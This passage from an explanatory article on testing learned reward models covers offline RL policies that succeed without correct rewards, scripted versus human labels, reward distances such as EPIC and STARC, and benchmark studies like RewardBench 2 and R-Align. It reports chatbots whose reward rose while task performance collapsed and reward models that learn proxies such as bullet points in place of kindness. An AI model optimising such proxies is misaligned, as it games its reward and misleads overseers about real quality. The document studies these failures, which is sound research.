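where $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and $V$ is the expected return. The cost $c$ is 1 for any combination of state and action that never occurs in the recordings, and 0 otherwise. The constraint therefore keeps the policy within the data for the whole run, which Li and colleagues call the survival instinct. For the one-legged robot, they removed the steps in which it falls, so falling leads out of the data. The policy has to keep hopping, and in the recordings the robots that hopped for longest had also mostly travelled furthest. If every policy that satisfies the constraint is good under the true reward, the choice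 of $\tilde r$ makes no difference.

A HalfCheetah run never ends early, so bad runs last as long as good ones. On a mixture of moderate and expert recordings, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward, 46.4 when every reward was set to zero, and 41.0 when the reward was negated.

### Which results this weakens

Kim and colleagues trained their policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), another of the five algorithms. Li and colleagues tested IQL on the same four locomotion datasets. The last three columns come from data without the falls.

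| Robot and recordings | Imitation | True reward | True reward, no falls | Zero reward, no falls | Negated reward, no falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg, mixed quality | 26.7 | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| One leg, half expert | 53.6 | 109.2 | 77.9 | 52.8 | 94.5 |
| Two legs, mixed quality | 19.3 | 57.7 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Two legs, half expert | 103.0 | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 | 70.7 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to Preference Transformer, whose policy scored 110 on that dataset. A zero reward gave 106 and imitation gave 103, so the score is almost no evidence about whether the learned reward is right. This may also explain why Rajaram and colleagues still got a policy that scored about 109 after reversing a fifth of the labels for a dataset of two-legged movement.

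The mixed-quality datasets are harder to interpret. Replacing the true reward with zeros lowered the scores from 61.0 to 16.5 and from 57.7 to 15.5, but this drop can't be attributed to the missing reward, because removing the falls while keeping the true reward lowered the scores even more. Li and colleagues suspect that IQL becomes unstable without falls to end the episodes.

Still, Preference Transformer's policies scored 85 and 71 on these two datasets, far above imitation, so its reward probably contributed something. Kim and colleagues' results don't include the obvious control, a policy trained on zero rewards in their own setup with the falls left in.

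Comparisons between reward models are better evidence than absolute scores. If the same algorithm trains two policies on the same recordings, each with a different learned reward, and one policy does much better, the recordings alone can't explain the difference. The reward that produced the better policy is more useful for that dataset, though it may still be wrong in many situations that the policy never reaches.

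*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoided D4RL because of Shin and colleagues' findings and used the Meta-World manipulation tasks instead. Policies can also succeed in Meta-World without a correct reward. Using IQL, Li and colleagues' robot arm closed a box in 58% of attempts when trained with the true reward and 54% when every reward was set to zero. However, their recordings came from a noisy scripted expert, and they ended each run at success, which helps create the bias that lets a policy succeed with a wrong reward. In the credit assignment study, the arm closed the box in under 2% of attempts when trained with the standard learned reward, so a good reward clearly mattered there. Pulling the lever is a less useful test, because training with the same standard reward led to success in 98% of attempts.

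Policies that do something the recordings don't show are much better evidence. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it, then trained policies for opposite preferences on the same recordings. The policy for clockwise spinning spun the pole that way for 128 of 200 steps, up from 71 in the recordings, and the policy for anticlockwise spinning raised the number of anticlockwise steps from 72 to 190. No bias in the recordings can explain both results. In a user study, all six participants also taught an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit.

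This criticism also does not apply to the backflips from earlier sections, because those robots learned by trial and error and had no recordings of backflips to imitate.

### Human and scripted labels

Labels can also differ depending on whether a person or a program provides them. Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with those from a program that adds up the task reward, and describe the disagreement rates as "quite high" across all tasks. In one AntMaze pair, the program selected the robot nearer the goal even though that robot had flipped over, while the human judge chose the other one.

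The best-scoring method depended on the type of label. On the locomotion tasks, Preference Transformer came first with human labels, but with scripted labels the older history-based model averaged 85.6, more than five points higher than Preference Transformer. On the mixed-quality dataset for the one-legged robot, the standard model scored 62.8 with scripted labels and 11.6 with human ones.

The comparison somewhat favors the program's labels over the human ones, because the scores measure how well each policy does under the task reward, which the program also used to choose its labels. A policy that learned to avoid a fast but ugly gait, as the human judges wanted, could score lower as a result.

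Tests that use only scripted labels, such as Verma and Metcalf's, show that a method can learn from a simulated judge that adds up a known reward. They can't show that the method suits people, which matters most for methods promoted as better accounts of human judgement. Failures with scripted labels are more likely than successes to carry over to human labels. If a reward model learns a proxy from tens of thousands of error-free labels, as Tien and colleagues' did, there is little reason to expect hurried human labels of the same recordings to correct it.

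### Comparing the two functions

Scripted labels have one great advantage, which is that the researcher knows the true reward and can compare the learned reward with it directly. EPIC, the distance that Tien and colleagues used, starts by replacing each reward with

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma\,r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma\,r(S,A,S')\bigr].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, drawn from distributions that the researcher chooses. Adding potential-based shaping to $r$ leaves $C(r)$ unchanged, because the potentials cancel. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

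The result can depend on which states the researcher samples. In the feeding task, the true reward was minus the spoon's distance from the mouth, and the learned reward followed the signed difference in position. If both depend only on where the spoon ends up after each step, the conversion only shifts them by a constant. Suppose the researcher samples positions evenly from 20 cm in front of the mouth up to the mouth. The two rewards are identical there, so the distance between them is 0. If the sample extends to 20 cm behind the mouth, their correlation is 0 and the distance between them is 0.71. The second number is the relevant one if the policy carries the spoon behind the head, but the researcher would have to watch the policy or guess what it might do to know to extend the sample.

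EPIC also combines states at random, so many of its transitions are physically impossible, such as a spoon that jumps across the room. Blake Wulfe and colleagues' dynamics-aware distance (2022) uses a model of the environment to favour transitions that could happen. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* adapts the conversion to data that cover few of the possible transitions. Joar Skalse and colleagues' STARC distances (2023) address a different weakness, which is that EPIC's distance is only loosely related to the harm done by optimising the wrong reward. The worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward is guaranteed to be small when the STARC distance is small, and large when the distance is large.

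These distances all compare the learned reward with the true one, so they can be used to test learning methods in simulation, where the true reward is known, but not to verify a reward learned from real people.

### Benchmark scores and trained chatbots

Developers of chatbots often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a set of prompts with answers of known quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores predict results. On most of its benchmark, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

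A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-$N$ selection well. The researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

With PPO training, however, a higher benchmark score did not reliably mean a better chatbot. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks, which had been 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely raised it. These had been built from a different base model than the chatbot or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise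 developers to copy the top-scoring model's training recipe rather than use the model itself.

The two uses differ roughly as expected from the earlier arithmetic. Choosing among 16 ordinary answers resembles the benchmark, whereas training moves the chatbot towards answers that the benchmark doesn't contain. But rare errors alone don't explain the separate finding that a shared base model matters.

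*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, reports weaker correlations. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of the chatbots trained on them with PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks. For best-of-$N$, the correlations were 0.26, 0.09 and 0.09, in the same order. All these values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the researchers ranked only six models. With so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance. The new benchmark may be better than the other two, but these figures are weak evidence that it predicts much.

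*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The two models had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right verdict, wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
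| Right verdict, wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right verdict, wrong reason, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then trained the same chatbot with each model. Its reward rose steadily in both cases. Its task performance also improved with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues attribute this to the share of correct verdicts that rest on unsound reasons, shown in the bottom three rows. In their example, someone is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but does so because that reply has bullet points. Training on such verdicts could teach a chatbot to use bullet points instead of being kind.

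This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two reward models, and they differ in more than their reasons. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched them. When the researchers tested it as a reward model, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons, under 6%. This may be partly because it was comparing its own reasons with references it had written.

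Their training experiment is more persuasive. When they trained Qwen3-14B further and rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required an acceptable reason, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share with wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. They report that chatbots trained with the second kind of reward model did better in science, coding and general tasks.

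### A new policy in a changed environment

A stronger test would put the learned reward where neither the old recordings nor the old policy can help it. For the parcel robot, it could go like this:

1. The researchers freeze the reward and collect no more labels.
2. They change the environment so that likely proxies no longer accompany the goal. The new building has a different layout, and half of its doorbells don't work.
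3. They train several new policies there from scratch, by trial and error. For comparison, they train others on a reward of zero and on a hand-written reward.
4. People who didn't label the original data compare pairs of runs, without knowing which reward produced which run.
5. The researchers score the same runs with the frozen reward and check whether it ranks them as people do.

The last step distinguishes a bad reward from bad training. Tien and colleagues did something similar by scoring each policy with both the learned reward and the true reward, but this step uses people's judgements in place of the true reward.

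Researchers have carried out parts of this test. McKinney and colleagues trained new policies on frozen rewards, but did so in the original environment. Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours of the cubes, but the accuracy they reported was for ranking pairs. Kim and colleagues compared their agents blind, but the same people served as labellers and judges, and the comparison left out pairs in which both agents failed. Those pairs can be informative, since one robot may fail harmlessly a step short of the goal while another falls down the stairs.

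A fair test changes the environment without depending on events that were impossible in the original, because comparisons can't determine the reward for those events. A robot that has only used lifts shouldn't fail because of a staircase. Moving familiar doors, bells and corridors around is a fairer change. The judges also need a good view of each run, because a robot that clips residents' feet would pass if nobody noticed.
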